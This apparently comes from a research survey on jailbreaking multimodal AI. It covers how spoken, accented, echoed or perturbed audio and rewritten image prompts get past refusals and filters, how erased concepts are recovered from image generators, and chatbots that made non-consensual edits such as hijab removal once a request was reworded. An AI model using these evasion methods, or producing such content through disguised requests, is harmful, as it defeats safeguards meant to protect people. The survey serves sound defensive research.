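A language model receives sound either as a transcript, as in older voice assistants, or as vectors from an audio encoder. Suppose someone takes two seconds to ask, "How do I bake a lemon cake?" A speech recogniser outputs seven words, which a text filter can check as if the user had typed them. Qwen3.5-Omni, which uses one vector for every 160 milliseconds of sound, represents the question as about 12 vectors, which a text filter cannot check. The vectors also carry tone, accent and background noise, so an attacker can vary more than the words.

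The transcription route is vulnerable to anything that causes recognition errors. In *SoundBreak* (2026), Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues added computed noise to recordings for Whisper, a widely used recogniser. When the distortion was severe, the attack succeeded more than 97% of the time. A filter can still check a garbled transcript, but on the direct route there may be no transcript at all. Feng, Li Liang and colleagues note in their survey *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) that text jailbreaks read aloud can be particularly effective against systems with no transcript to inspect.

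A developer can run a speech recogniser alongside a model that takes audio directly, and pass the transcript through a text filter. This would catch a harmful request in clear speech, but it would miss a perturbation that sounds like hiss, because the transcript would contain no harmful words.

### Spoken requests and written ones

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known early comparison in *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*. They converted 350 harmful questions from the FigStep set to synthetic speech and gave each model five attempts at each question. They used Llama Guard 3, a guard model, to judge the replies. The table shows the share of questions that drew at least one harmful reply. The middle column matters because the spoken test included a typed request for detailed steps, which can itself make a model more compliant.

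| Model | Question typed | Typed, with request for steps | Spoken, with request for steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 19.7% | 44.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 21.0% | 28.5% | 56.7% |
| SALMONN-7B | 32.8% | 63.9% | 67.3% |
| SALMONN-13B | 45.4% | 70.3% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

Speech added about 30 points on the two Qwen models but no more than five on the SALMONN models, where the wording accounted for most of the effect. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused nearly every request in all three forms. But when Yang and colleagues broke up the harmful words in the recording and had the model reassemble them, they succeeded on 70.7% of a different set of requests.

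Pairing typed questions with silence or random noise changed the success rate on Qwen-Audio by up to 32.6 points. Blank pictures had a similar effect on some older VLMs.

Newer models refuse openly harmful speech much more reliably. *MUSE* (2026) put 200 harmful requests to three models that accept text, images, sound and video. These are the refusal rates for single requests with no further disguise:

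| Form of the request | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen3-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 92% | 99% | 97% |
| Image | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Audio | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| Video with sound | 92% | 92% | 94% |
| Video, sound on a separate track | 93% | 94% | 98% |

The largest difference between text and audio is three points, or about six requests. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) likewise found that models refused harmful requests almost as often in speech as in text, and Gemini 3 Pro refused 92.1% of harmful requests in clean recordings.

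Results differed for the less blatant requests in *RedVox* (2026). Savoldi, Papi and colleagues had volunteers record harmful requests and stereotypes in their own voices, in five languages. The released set has 26 voices. GPT-5.5 judged replies from eight models, and its agreement with human labels on whether a reply was acceptable was 0.79, where 1 is perfect. The share of clearly unsafe replies ranged from 1.1% for GPT-realtime-2 to 21.9% for the open model Voxtral. With borderline replies included, speech was the weakest format overall, with rates of 10% to 44%. Most of the open models also did worse when silence or noise accompanied a typed request.

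The two sets of results are compatible if safety training covers obvious requests in every modality but borderline ones mainly in text. Some of the gap in *RedVox* may also come from a difference in format, since a volunteer might speak a stereotype and type a question about it, whereas the text version put both in one typed sentence. GPT-realtime-2's rate was low partly because it misunderstood requests, which was the only reason 9.9% of its replies were harmless.

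Whether speech or text is the weaker input varies by model. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) wrapped requests in stories and found that audio raised the average success rate on OpenAI's models by about ten percentage points over text, while Qwen2.5-Omni was more vulnerable to text. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found small differences in the toxicity of replies, with Phi-4 more toxic on audio and Qwen2 more toxic on text.

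### Accents, languages and delivery

In *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (2025), Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr translated 520 harmful English requests into five other languages and generated speech from the English and translated versions. They chose five open models that had refused at least 94% of harmful requests in an earlier test, and they used Llama Guard 3 to classify the replies.

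In German, the average success rate was 3.9% for typed requests and 12.3% for spoken ones. In English, it was slightly higher for typed requests, at 2.4% against 2.0%. The paper's headline claim that spoken attacks succeed 3.1 times as often is based only on the German figures. Averaged over all the models and languages, spoken requests succeeded about 6.2% of the time and typed ones about 3.9%, a ratio of 1.6.

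Roh and colleagues tested accents with two kinds of synthetic voice. Attacks using voices trained on accented English, such as Kenyan or Singaporean, had an average success rate of 2.5%. The average was 11.4% for voices built for other languages, such as Korean or Arabic, reading English text. Reverberation had a much larger effect. One type raised the average over the six languages from 6.2% to 33.6%. The highest rate for any accent was 61.3%, for Kenyan-accented English with reverberation on the model MERaLiON. The judge labelled replies only as safe or unsafe, so these rates may include replies that would not have helped anyone carry out the request.

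The newer recordings of real people support the finding about language more than the one about accent. Savoldi and colleagues found unsafe replies to 5.1% of English requests and 10.0% of requests in the other four languages. But in five of the eight models, the difference between native and non-native English speakers was negligible or not statistically significant. The strongest effect was in GPT-realtime-2, which gave non-native speakers more harmless but irrelevant replies. Roh and colleagues' second group of voices may therefore have tested how models handle unnatural speech more than how they treat accented speakers.

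The emotion in a speaker's voice may also affect whether a model refuses. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) measured Qwen2-Audio's activations along its refusal direction and found a weaker internal signal to refuse when speech sounded urgent. Neutral speech scored +0.42, fast speech −0.18, a commanding tone −0.24 and panic −0.31. The commanding voice came from a different speaker, which could explain its score, and the paper presents the measurements as exploratory.

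Feng and colleagues let an attacker try many voices. They tested ten open models on 100 harmful requests, delivered only as synthetic speech. A plain reading succeeded 7.1% of the time. With 20 versions that varied in language, accent, emotion, age, gender and speed, at least one succeeded for 45.8% of requests. Much of that increase could come from having 20 chances. If each version had an independent 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 would work is

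1 − (1 − 0.03)^20 ≈ 0.46

Real attempts are not independent, because some requests are easier than others. A better comparison is with 20 versions that varied only in sound processing, such as pitch, noise or tempo, which succeeded on 22.3% of requests. The choice of voice and language therefore seems to matter. The attack is also slow, taking about 75 seconds per request, whereas rewriting the request as a story took 12 seconds and succeeded 37.6% of the time.

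In *Beyond Text*, Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025) tested simple edits on commercial models, using 1,140 audio, 570 image and 190 text prompts (1,900 in total). The prompts covered general harms, child sexual exploitation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Four models received images and three received audio, and GPT-4.1 judged the replies.

On the weapons prompts, plain synthetic speech succeeded 25% of the time on GPT-4o's audio version and 19% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding an echo raised the rate to 74% on GPT-4o's audio version, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 75%. On general harms, most edits succeeded less than 10% of the time. The highest rate on the exploitation prompts was 63.3%, on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that was 19 successes out of only 30 prompts for each edit. The best image attack succeeded on 89% of weapons prompts against a Llama 4 model.

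Kumar and colleagues contrast a 0% attack success rate against GPT-4o using text with 74% using audio, but the text figure comes from a different version of the model, the one that reads images. The rise from 25% to 74% when an echo is added is more convincing, since the model and the requests stayed the same. It is unclear why an echo matters so much on one subject and so little on others, though Kumar and colleagues suggest that safety training covers general harms more thoroughly than specialised ones.

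### Computed perturbations of the waveform

An attacker with white-box access can also compute a change to the waveform, using the same gradient method as for pixels. Hussain and colleagues used this method on models that take sound, video and text together, changing only the sound. Their main target was VideoLLaMA2, from 2024. They computed one perturbation to add to every recording and counted how many previously correct answers became wrong.

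The most effective single objective pushed the audio encoder's embedding away from its original position. It flipped 89.1% of the correct answers to multiple-choice questions about video clips. Combining all six objectives raised that share to 96.0% and cut the model's accuracy from 95.6% to 3.9%, even though the video was unchanged. The model remained nearly as confident in its answers as before.

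Like the misdescription attacks on images, these attacks succeeded when the model answered an ordinary question wrongly. They therefore degrade the model's reasoning but do not get it to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

The 96% attack also used a strong perturbation. Its signal-to-noise ratio was −6.2 decibels, which means the added noise was about four times as powerful as the original sound. Hussain and colleagues describe attacks with low distortion and a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 0 decibels, the level at which the sound and the added noise are equally strong. The best attack that met both limits succeeded 56.2% of the time.

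Transfer was limited. The combined perturbation, computed on general video clips, flipped only 13.8% of correct answers about musical performances. The test of transfer between models used a much weaker objective, which succeeded 10.3% of the time on VideoLLaMA2, 4.6% on Qwen2.5-Omni and 3.6% on Qwen3-Omni. That attack rarely worked even on VideoLLaMA2, its target, so the test is weak evidence about whether stronger attacks would transfer. The embeddings are more informative. The encoder attack reduced the cosine similarity between original and altered sounds to 0.50 in VideoLLaMA2's encoder, but only to 0.75 and 0.70 in the encoders of the two Qwen models.

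In the version published at the ACL conference in July 2026, Hussain and colleagues also simulated how rooms reflect sound, and report that the perturbations remained effective. A real attack would also have to survive background noise, the loudspeaker, the microphone and audio compression. Cullen, Marchant and colleagues (2026), in *Room for Error*, argue that researchers have simplified the acoustics because it is difficult to move from digital tests to physical ones. There is some evidence from real playback. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, showed that computed noise played through the air can affect other people's use of models such as Qwen2-Audio. Their attacks included getting an assistant to change a calendar event.

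Sound seems to work best in jailbreaks when combined with text. In *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models*, Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow (2026) typed each harmful request and optimised two additions to it, a string of text and a perturbed recording. They had white-box access to four open models and used Llama Guard 3 to judge replies to 480 requests not used to train the attack.

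Optimised text alone had a success rate of 90.9% on Qwen2-Audio and 59% on Qwen2.5-Omni, but only 3.0% on Gemma 3N. Optimised sound alone was weaker than text, perhaps because the speech encoder dampens small changes. Together they succeeded 1.5 to 20 times as often as either did alone. A 20-fold rise is possible only from a rate of 5% or less, so the largest increases came where a single-modality attack had rarely worked. Those cases matter most to a developer because a model can pass separate tests of text and sound but still be vulnerable to the combination, as Gemma 3N was.

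Krishnan and colleagues also tried optimising the text first and the sound afterwards. This took a quarter to a sixth of the computing time and lowered the success rate by about ten points on average. The text and the sound therefore need little coordination, which fits the researchers' view that the two exploit partly separate weaknesses.

### Defences made for audio

*Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, June 2025) still listed a lack of defences aimed at audio-visual jailbreaks as an open problem. Researchers have since proposed several defences for audio, but few tests compare them under the same conditions.

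In one such test, Feng and colleagues tried two defences on their ten open models. The first, VoiceShield, is a guard model built on Whisper that screens recordings before they reach the language model. The second was a standing instruction to the model to be careful. The table gives attack success rates, and its last column gives the share of 100 harmless requests that the models refused.

| Defence | Plain reading | Spoken jailbreak | Story | 20 voices | 20 sound edits | Harmless requests refused |
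|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 17.6% | 37.6% | 45.8% | 22.3% | 17.1% |
| VoiceShield | 4.4% | 0.4% | 16.2% | 44.1% | 18.9% | 30.7% |
| Instruction | 0.3% | 7.3% | 9.7% | 9.8% | 2.2% | 46.1% |

VoiceShield stopped nearly all the openly worded jailbreaks but did almost nothing against an attacker who could keep changing voices. The instruction worked against every attack but made the model refuse nearly half of all harmless requests. Averaged over all the attacks Feng and colleagues tried, VoiceShield lowered attack success by 8 points and raised harmless refusals by 14, while the instruction lowered success by 18 and raised refusals by 29. The ratio is almost the same for both defences, although Feng and colleagues call VoiceShield the more precise of the two. *Omni-UBench* (2026) found a related weakness in guard models that cover every modality: they still struggle with harmful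 intent concealed across modalities.

Other defences alter the recording. Random noise can disrupt a computed perturbation, but it leaves a clearly spoken harmful request intact. ALMGuard instead adds a computed perturbation in frequency bands chosen to trigger the model's existing safety behaviour with little effect on the meaning of speech. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) calls it a pioneering effort of this kind.

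A third group of defences works inside the model. SARSteer shifts activations towards refusal, and SPIRIT replaces or switches off the neurons most sensitive to an attack. Both need access to the model's internals, so only its developer or someone running an open model can use them. Hussain and colleagues note that SPIRIT shows a trade-off between robustness and usefulness.

*AEGIS* (2026), which also relies on internal signals, has one of the broader evaluations. It covers six open models and attacks that include altered sound, several languages and conversations between speakers, and it measures over-refusal with harmless spoken requests. The comparison with ALMGuard, SARSteer, two training-based defences and transcription by Whisper covers only Qwen2-Audio, a model from 2024, because several of these defences need model-specific access or extra training.

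## Attacks on image and video generators

An image generator cannot refuse a request in words, so its developers have to put safeguards around it or change what it can draw. Developers can protect a text-to-image system in four places. Two are the usual input and output filters, which check the prompt and the finished picture. They can also retrain the text encoder so that it maps forbidden requests to harmless embeddings, or change the generator so that it no longer draws certain things.

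Commercial systems combine several of these defences. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes a monitor that checks all input text and images and the output image. The monitor is a multimodal model trained to reason about what a prompt is for. In a chat assistant, the language model that receives the request can also refuse it, but this extra layer leads to more refusals of harmless requests. In OpenAI's 2025 tests of GPT-4o's image generation, the filters alone avoided unsafe results 96.9% of the time and avoided wrongly refusing harmless requests 89.9% of the time. With the chat model's refusals added, the figures were 97.5% and 83.0%.

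### Different words, nearby embeddings

A simple prompt filter works on words, while the generator works on the embedding. Suppose a filter blocks every prompt that contains the word "cake", and a toy encoder produces these made-up vectors:

| Prompt | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the first prompt | Word filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a birthday cake" | (5, 12) | 1 | Blocks |
| "an iced sponge with candles" | (3, 4) | 0.97 | Passes |
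| "a cake of soap" | (12, −5) | 0 | Blocks |

The generator would draw nearly the same picture for the first two prompts. The filter blocks the soap prompt but allows the sponge prompt. Banning more words would help only a little, because the encoder's training pushes all descriptions of a cake towards the same region.

SneakyPrompt (2023) automated the search for prompts that pass a safety filter and still produce the intended picture. It swapped parts of a blocked prompt for other tokens and used the system's responses to guide the next swap. MMA-Diffusion (2024) attacked both the prompt filter and the output checker. It moved a prompt's embedding towards that of a forbidden prompt without using the forbidden words, and it perturbed an input picture so that the checker would miss the result.

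These attacks worked well on open generators with weak safeguards. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) re-ran SneakyPrompt on a local version of Stable Diffusion that steers away from unsafe content. The attack succeeded 100% of the time, as originally reported, but it never succeeded on DALL·E 3, an OpenAI generator from 2023. Two later methods that rewrite prompts, PGJ and MACPrompt, succeeded 96% and 92% of the time on local models and also never succeeded on DALL·E 3.

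The output checker probably accounts for some of this. An attack that perfectly matches a forbidden prompt's embedding produces the forbidden picture, which the checker can easily recognise. Kharlapenko and colleagues found some evidence for this in a test system with adjustable moderation. They trained an attack model against a lenient output checker, and 13.0% of its images passed the checker and broke the rules. When they made the checker strict without changing the generator, none did.

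### What gets past recent commercial systems

Kharlapenko and colleagues at White Circle, an AI security company, developed an attack that searches for general prompt-writing strategies, whereas most earlier methods edit one prompt at a time. They used 2,500 image requests per system for the search, then 1,500 more on the five best strategies. They tried each prompt three times and counted it as a success if at least one image broke the rules.

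The table gives the results for the strictest public settings the researchers tested. People checked the nudity results. For the other categories, the researchers mostly multiplied the automated judge's estimate of the attack success rate by the share of its positive verdicts that people confirmed in a sample.

| Forbidden content | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 (Google) | GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
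| Nudity | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

GPT-Image-2 looks very safe on nudity, the first row, but that result is a poor guide to the other categories. Kharlapenko and colleagues use nudity to compare methods because human graders agreed on it best. The columns are not strictly comparable either, since two of the DALL·E 3 results used a different model to write the prompts. The rates are also for prompts produced by a long search, so an ordinary user who tried a few prompts would succeed much less often.

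The rates are also far below some that earlier studies reported for DALL·E 3, and much of the gap comes from the judges used. When Kharlapenko and colleagues ran an earlier method called RPG-RT, NudeNet, the classifier that method relies on, counted successes for 17 of 33 prompts. Their own judge found three violating images in 990. NudeNet also misses real violations. On pictures from DALL·E 3, it caught only 8% of the violations that people confirmed. Another common judge, InternVL2, caught 79%, but only 35% of the pictures it flagged were real violations. These pictures had already passed DALL·E 3's own checker, as would any that reached an extra output checker, so they were unusually hard cases. Both classifiers would presumably do better on a random sample.

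The graders were members of the research team, and the tests of older methods were best-effort reproductions, according to the paper. White Circle withheld the working prompts and strategies, and its policy was to coordinate with the affected companies before publication. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a system card for ChatGPT Images 2.6, so GPT-Image-2 is no longer the company's newest image model.

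Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Mindgard got nude and gory images from Grok with a simple prompt that had already worked on ChatGPT. The prompt did not explicitly ask for such content, so a word filter would have had little to detect. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem in ChatGPT, but in June the researchers produced a new image by another method. These few images show that the safeguards can fail, but they do not establish how often this happens.

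### Teaching a generator to forget

Anyone who downloads an open generator can delete the filters that came with it. Concept erasure is an attempt to get round this by changing the generator's parameters, so that it no longer draws a chosen thing (nudity, say, or a gun, or one painter's style) and still draws everything else. *LURE* (2026) expresses the aim as finding parameters θ that minimise the average of

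‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅)‖² + γ‖θ − θ_0‖²

As in the earlier formula for diffusion models, ε_θ is the predicted noise. The embedding of the concept's name is c, the embedding of an empty prompt is ∅, and the original parameters are θ_0. The squared difference in noise falls as the generator comes to respond to the name as it would to an empty prompt. The γ term penalises large changes to the parameters, which protects pictures of other concepts.

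ESD, a much-copied method from 2023, pushes the generator away from the concept. In the form that Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, use for their own method, the edited generator learns to predict

ε* = ε_0(∅) − λ[ε_0(c) − ε_0(∅)]

where ε_0 is the original generator's prediction. Suppose that at one point in the picture the original predicts 2 for an empty prompt and 5 for "cat", so the word adds 3. With λ = 1, the edited generator learns to predict 2 − 3 = −1. The word now pushes the picture away from cats as strongly as it used to push towards them.

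Both formulas change how the generator responds to particular embeddings, but neither requires it to lose the ability to draw a cat. Other embeddings that used to produce cats may still do so, which is the sponge cake problem inside the generator.

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes several earlier attempts to recover erased concepts. Pham and colleagues (2024) learned new embeddings that brought the concepts back, and UnlearnDiffAtk searches for prompts that do the same. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) explains that these searches look for a prompt that makes the edited generator's noise predictions match the original's. Other tests, which need no search, give the edited generator a picture that is missing a piece or only partly denoised and check whether it fills in the erased concept. Many erasure methods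 leave traces that such tests detect.

One defence is to search for these prompts during erasure and train against them. AdvUnlearn (2024) did this and resisted adversarial prompts much better than ESD. Plain adversarial training made ordinary images worse, so AdvUnlearn also trained the generator to keep performing well on harmless prompts, which limited the damage but did not eliminate it. A 2026 erasure method, also called *AEGIS* but unrelated to the audio defence, was motivated by doubt that erasing a single prompt can remove everything a generator has learned about a concept.

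### Removed, or only disconnected from its name?

Li, Xiong and colleagues used several methods to erase guns from Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned each edited generator on four pictures of a dog, as a hobbyist might to get portraits of a pet. The table shows how often guns appeared before and after fine-tuning, with ordinary prompts and with UnlearnDiffAtk.

| Erasure method | Ordinary prompts, before | Ordinary prompts, after | UnlearnDiffAtk, before | UnlearnDiffAtk, after |
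|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 20% | 51% |
| UCE | 8% | 10% | 36% | 48% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 14% | 10% | 48% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 8% | 36% | 56% |
| SHACE (their own) | 0% | 6% | 10% | 16% |

Four pictures of a dog contain no information about guns, so whatever the generator drew afterwards must have come from something the erasure had left in place. At least for ESD and Co-Erasing, the erased concept is better described as "disconnected" than "removed".

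SHACE tries to make erasure last by editing outside 30 attention heads (small units within the attention layers) that change little during ordinary fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, guns returned in 34% of cases without this protection and 6% with it. The explanation is less well supported than the result, because protecting 30 randomly chosen heads gave a slightly lower rate of 4%. The choice of heads made a difference mainly against UnlearnDiffAtk, where the rate was 42% with random heads and 16% with SHACE, and most of that difference existed before fine-tuning.

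The extra durability did not seem to reduce image quality. Before fine-tuning, SHACE had an FID of 32.1, compared with 32.8 for ESD and 35.6 for UCE. FID measures how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. The paper acknowledges that neither SHACE nor other methods that edit parameters can guarantee protection against someone who fine-tunes the model on pictures of the erased concept itself.

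Shi and colleagues instead compared the generator's internal activations for pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept, such as "cat" and "dog". With a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into separate features, they found the features that responded less to the concept after erasure. They then added the original generator's response on a few dozen of these features to the edited generator as it generated new scenes, without changing the prompts or parameters. The table shows how often a detector found the erased concept in a selection of their results.

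| Erased concept | ESD, cross-attention layers | ESD, other layers | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 74% | 10% | 76% |
| Fire hydrant | 69% | 18% | 92% |
| Bicycle | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nudity | 71% | 48% | 59% |
| Van Gogh's style | 12% | 0% | 15% |
| Monet's style | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Adding the same values to random features produced the concept at most 6% of the time in these cases. The reported rates are somewhat inflated, since each comes from the better of two ways of choosing where to intervene.

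The layers edited by the two versions of ESD may partly explain their different results. The prompt's vectors influence the picture through the cross-attention layers, so an edit there could easily disconnect an object's name while leaving the model able to draw the object. Edits to other layers left less of the cat and the fire hydrant to recover. But bicycles still came back every time, so the choice of layers can't fully explain what was recovered.

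The added values came from the original generator, so the audit supplies some information about cats as well as steering the output. A generator might assemble a cat from that information even if erasure had destroyed its own. Some of the recovered pictures had only the right textures or parts. The zeros rule out recovery only for the directions and strengths that Shi and colleagues tried, so the generator could still contain Monet's style.

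A better test of whether erasure removes a concept, such as cats, would include a second generator that had never seen it. If the same perturbation, or the same fine-tuning on dog pictures, brought cats back in the erased generator but had no effect in the other, then knowledge of cats had survived the erasure. If both generators behaved alike, the knowledge was more likely removed. Training a second generator from scratch takes a lot of compute, so fine-tuning only the erased generator on dog pictures is an attractive substitute. The dog pictures give it no information about cats, so if cats returned, that would be hard to explain unless some knowledge of them had survived.

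Both studies are from November 2026, but their main experiments used versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022. Newer generators such as Qwen-Image-2.0 take their prompt embedding from a full vision-language model, and erasure may work differently in them.

### When the request includes a picture

Generators are increasingly used to edit existing pictures. GPT-4o's image generation could take in images and transform them, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). Editing makes forbidden content harder to define. A picture of someone in a bikini is usually harmless, but an edit that puts a real woman in one without her consent is abusive, and the difference may not be visible in either the finished picture or the text prompt. Erasing the concept of a bikini from the model would be a poor defence because it would also block harmless pictures.

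Such edits have been easy to get. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) relays a WIRED report that people used Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photos of clothed women into revealing ones. The OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (July 2026) summarises an AI Forensics investigation in which seven of nine image-editing tools on the model-sharing site Hugging Face produced fake nudes. An attack success rate would be meaningless for these tools because nobody had to bypass anything.

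Even when a system has a rule against an edit, rewording the request can get around it. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) reports that the Guardian asked the three chatbots to remove the hijab from a woman in an AI-generated picture. ChatGPT and Grok complied. Gemini refused, saying that it could not alter a real person's appearance without consent, but it removed the hijab when the Guardian asked for a more "western" look. A test on one picture can't establish how often this happens.

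Users can also put instructions in the picture itself. ChatGPT Images 2.5 lets them mark the changes they want directly on the image, as the Chinese outlet 字母榜 reported in *GPT Image 2.5来了，OpenAI开始抄Banana的作业* (2026). If someone circles part of a photo and draws an arrow, there is no text for a text filter to check. OpenAI's monitor receives the images as well as the text, but it has to interpret the marks in the context of that photo, much as a VLM has to combine a picture with a vague question in the split requests described earlier. All the editing failures above involved typed requests or tools without effective safeguards, so they provide little evidence of how well a monitor handles drawn instructions.

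Editing also gives an attacker more chances. The attacker can perturb the input photo, as MMA-Diffusion does, or spread the attack over several steps. Liu and colleagues list an attack called ColJailBreak (2024) that generates a picture from a prompt with the unsafe words replaced, then adds the harmful part by editing. A checker that compares each edit only with the previous picture could miss a gradual move toward harmful content.

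Video generators share these problems and have another because their output changes over time. Liu and colleagues describe them as having a part that interprets the prompt and a part that draws, like image generators, plus a component that governs how the frames change. An output checker that looks at single frames can miss what the frames show in sequence. A hand near a vase, a vase in mid-air and pieces on the floor are each harmless images, but together they may show someone deliberately smashing the vase.

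Checking every frame strictly creates the opposite problem. A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second has 240 frames. If a checker wrongly flagged one harmless frame in a thousand, independently each time, the share of harmless clips it blocked would be

1 − (1 − 0.001)^240 ≈ 0.21

Real errors would cluster because neighbouring frames look alike, so the share would be lower. But a checker that is accurate enough for single images may still make too many errors on video. Liu and colleagues' example of harmful video comes from T2VSafetyBench, a 2024 set of tests for text-to-video models. The success rates for commercial systems in this section all come from still images, so they don't measure how often a current video generator would fail.

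## Why refusals learned from text fail on other inputs

Models that answer in text usually refuse a harmful request when someone types it plainly, yet many attacks get past those refusals with a picture or a recording. There are four main explanations:

- Safety training covered mostly text.
- A picture pushes the model's activations (its internal vectors) away from the region that triggers refusal.
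- The model works out the harmful meaning too late to refuse.
- The attack exploits weaknesses in the encoder that safety training never touched.

More than one of these can be true, but they make different predictions.

### Safety training that covered mostly text

Refusals may fail on other inputs because models learn to refuse from examples, most of which are text. Image vectors can enter a language model almost at right angles to word vectors, as they do in GLM-5.2, so refusals learned from text may not carry over to images. If this is right, harmful requests should succeed more often as images than as text, and adding vision to a model should not stop it from refusing harmful typed requests.

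The prediction about typed requests holds up fairly well. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which the language model itself lost little of its safety during training on images. This is evidence against the rival idea that such training makes the model forget its refusals. The paper also describes ETA, a 2024 method that reduces unsafe replies by converting image vectors to word vectors. This suggests that refusals are tied to word vectors, although the conversion may also remove details the model needs to understand the request.

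The prediction about pictures does not hold for many newer models. In the *MMJailBench* tests by Wang and colleagues, typed instructions succeeded ten percentage points more often on average than instructions written in an image. The table shows the difference in success rate, in percentage points, between the most and least effective versions of each component of an attack.

| Model | Average success rate | Wording | Kind of picture | Typed or written in an image |
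|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.2% | 8.8 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.0% | 32.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.5% | 59.7 | 7.8 | 34.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 40.6% | 35.3 | 4.6 | 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.5% | 90.8 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| GLM-4.6V | 78.4% | 62.6 | 11.3 | 1.5 |

Wording mattered more than the other two factors in 15 of the 16 models, and stories, academic analyses and structured templates worked best. The comparison slightly favours wording, because six wordings will tend to produce a wider range of results than two ways of giving the instructions. The gap between those two ways, shown in the last column, exceeded 30 points in three models (Gemini 3 Flash, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and Kimi K2.5). Typed instructions must have been more successful in all three, because otherwise the overall average could not favour them by ten points.

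A broader explanation fits better, which is that models most reliably refuse the kinds of request their training covered, in any modality. Success rates also varied by subject. Qwen3-VL-Plus gave harmful answers to 80.8% of requests about cyber abuse but 43.4% of requests about violence. Wang and colleagues take such differences as a sign that safety training covers subjects unevenly.

### Pictures that shift activations away from refusal

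In text models, researchers can estimate a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to illustrate the method.

Suppose a model's activations average (1, 1) on typed harmless requests and (5, 1) on typed harmful ones. The difference is (4, 0), so the refusal direction runs along the first coordinate, and suppose the model refuses whenever that coordinate is above 3. If attaching a picture to a harmful request moves its activation by (−3, 4), from (5, 1) to (2, 5), the first coordinate drops below 3 and the model answers. The cosine similarity between this shift and the direction from harmful to harmless is 3/5 = 0.6.

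Removing only the part of the shift along the refusal direction changes the activation to (5, 5). The model then refuses again but keeps the picture's content, which the second number represents. If this explanation is right, attacks that cause larger shifts towards "harmless" should succeed more often, and removing those shifts should restore refusals.

Zou and colleagues tested the first prediction on LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4, and the second on the same two models and three other VLMs. They compared each picture with a written caption of it, which changed the modality but kept the content similar. A classifier trained on text activations labelled about 70% of harmful requests with pictures as safe. The cosine similarity with the "harmless" direction was above 0.7 for successful attacks and below 0.2 for refused ones. That is only a correlation, but they also tried removing the shift.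 This cut the success rate of pictures with written phrases from 69.3% to 39.7% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, with similar drops on the other four models. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the reduced rate was lower than the 49.2% for typed questions, so the correction may have done more than undo the picture's effect.

*VLM-Guard* (2025) describes a similar experiment with blank pictures, which raised LLaVA's attack success rate from 15% to 34%. In a two-dimensional plot of the activations, harmful and harmless requests were largely separate without the picture but overlapped when it was added. Changing the activations along the safety direction lowered the rate with the picture to 6%, but it also lowered the rate for text alone from 15% to 4%. This shows that the intervention can strengthen refusals, but not that blank pictures weaken them by changing activations along the same direction.

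A competing account holds that the model still recognises the harm but fails to refuse. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, point out that earlier tests often moved the harmful words from the text into the picture, so the model may not have understood the request. They instead kept the whole harmful request in the text and added a picture. In LLaVA's activations, one direction separated harmless requests from harmful ones, and a second separated refused requests from successful attacks. Many of the harmful replies also contained safety warnings. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) uses "informed compliance" for cases where the model recognises the harm but answers anyway, and "deflection" for cases where it answers without noticing the harm.

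The best evidence for this account comes from interventions in both directions. When Wei and colleagues pushed the activations of refused requests towards those of successful attacks, 67.7% to 80.1% of the requests succeeded. Removing the corresponding part of the shift caused by the picture cut the success rate on one set of LLaVA attacks from 84.9% to 12.4%, while an earlier correction from Zou and colleagues cut it only to 72.9%. The earlier correction worked better on another model, ShareGPT4V, where it cut success from 71.7% to 26.5%, so the comparison is less decisive than the LLaVA results suggest.

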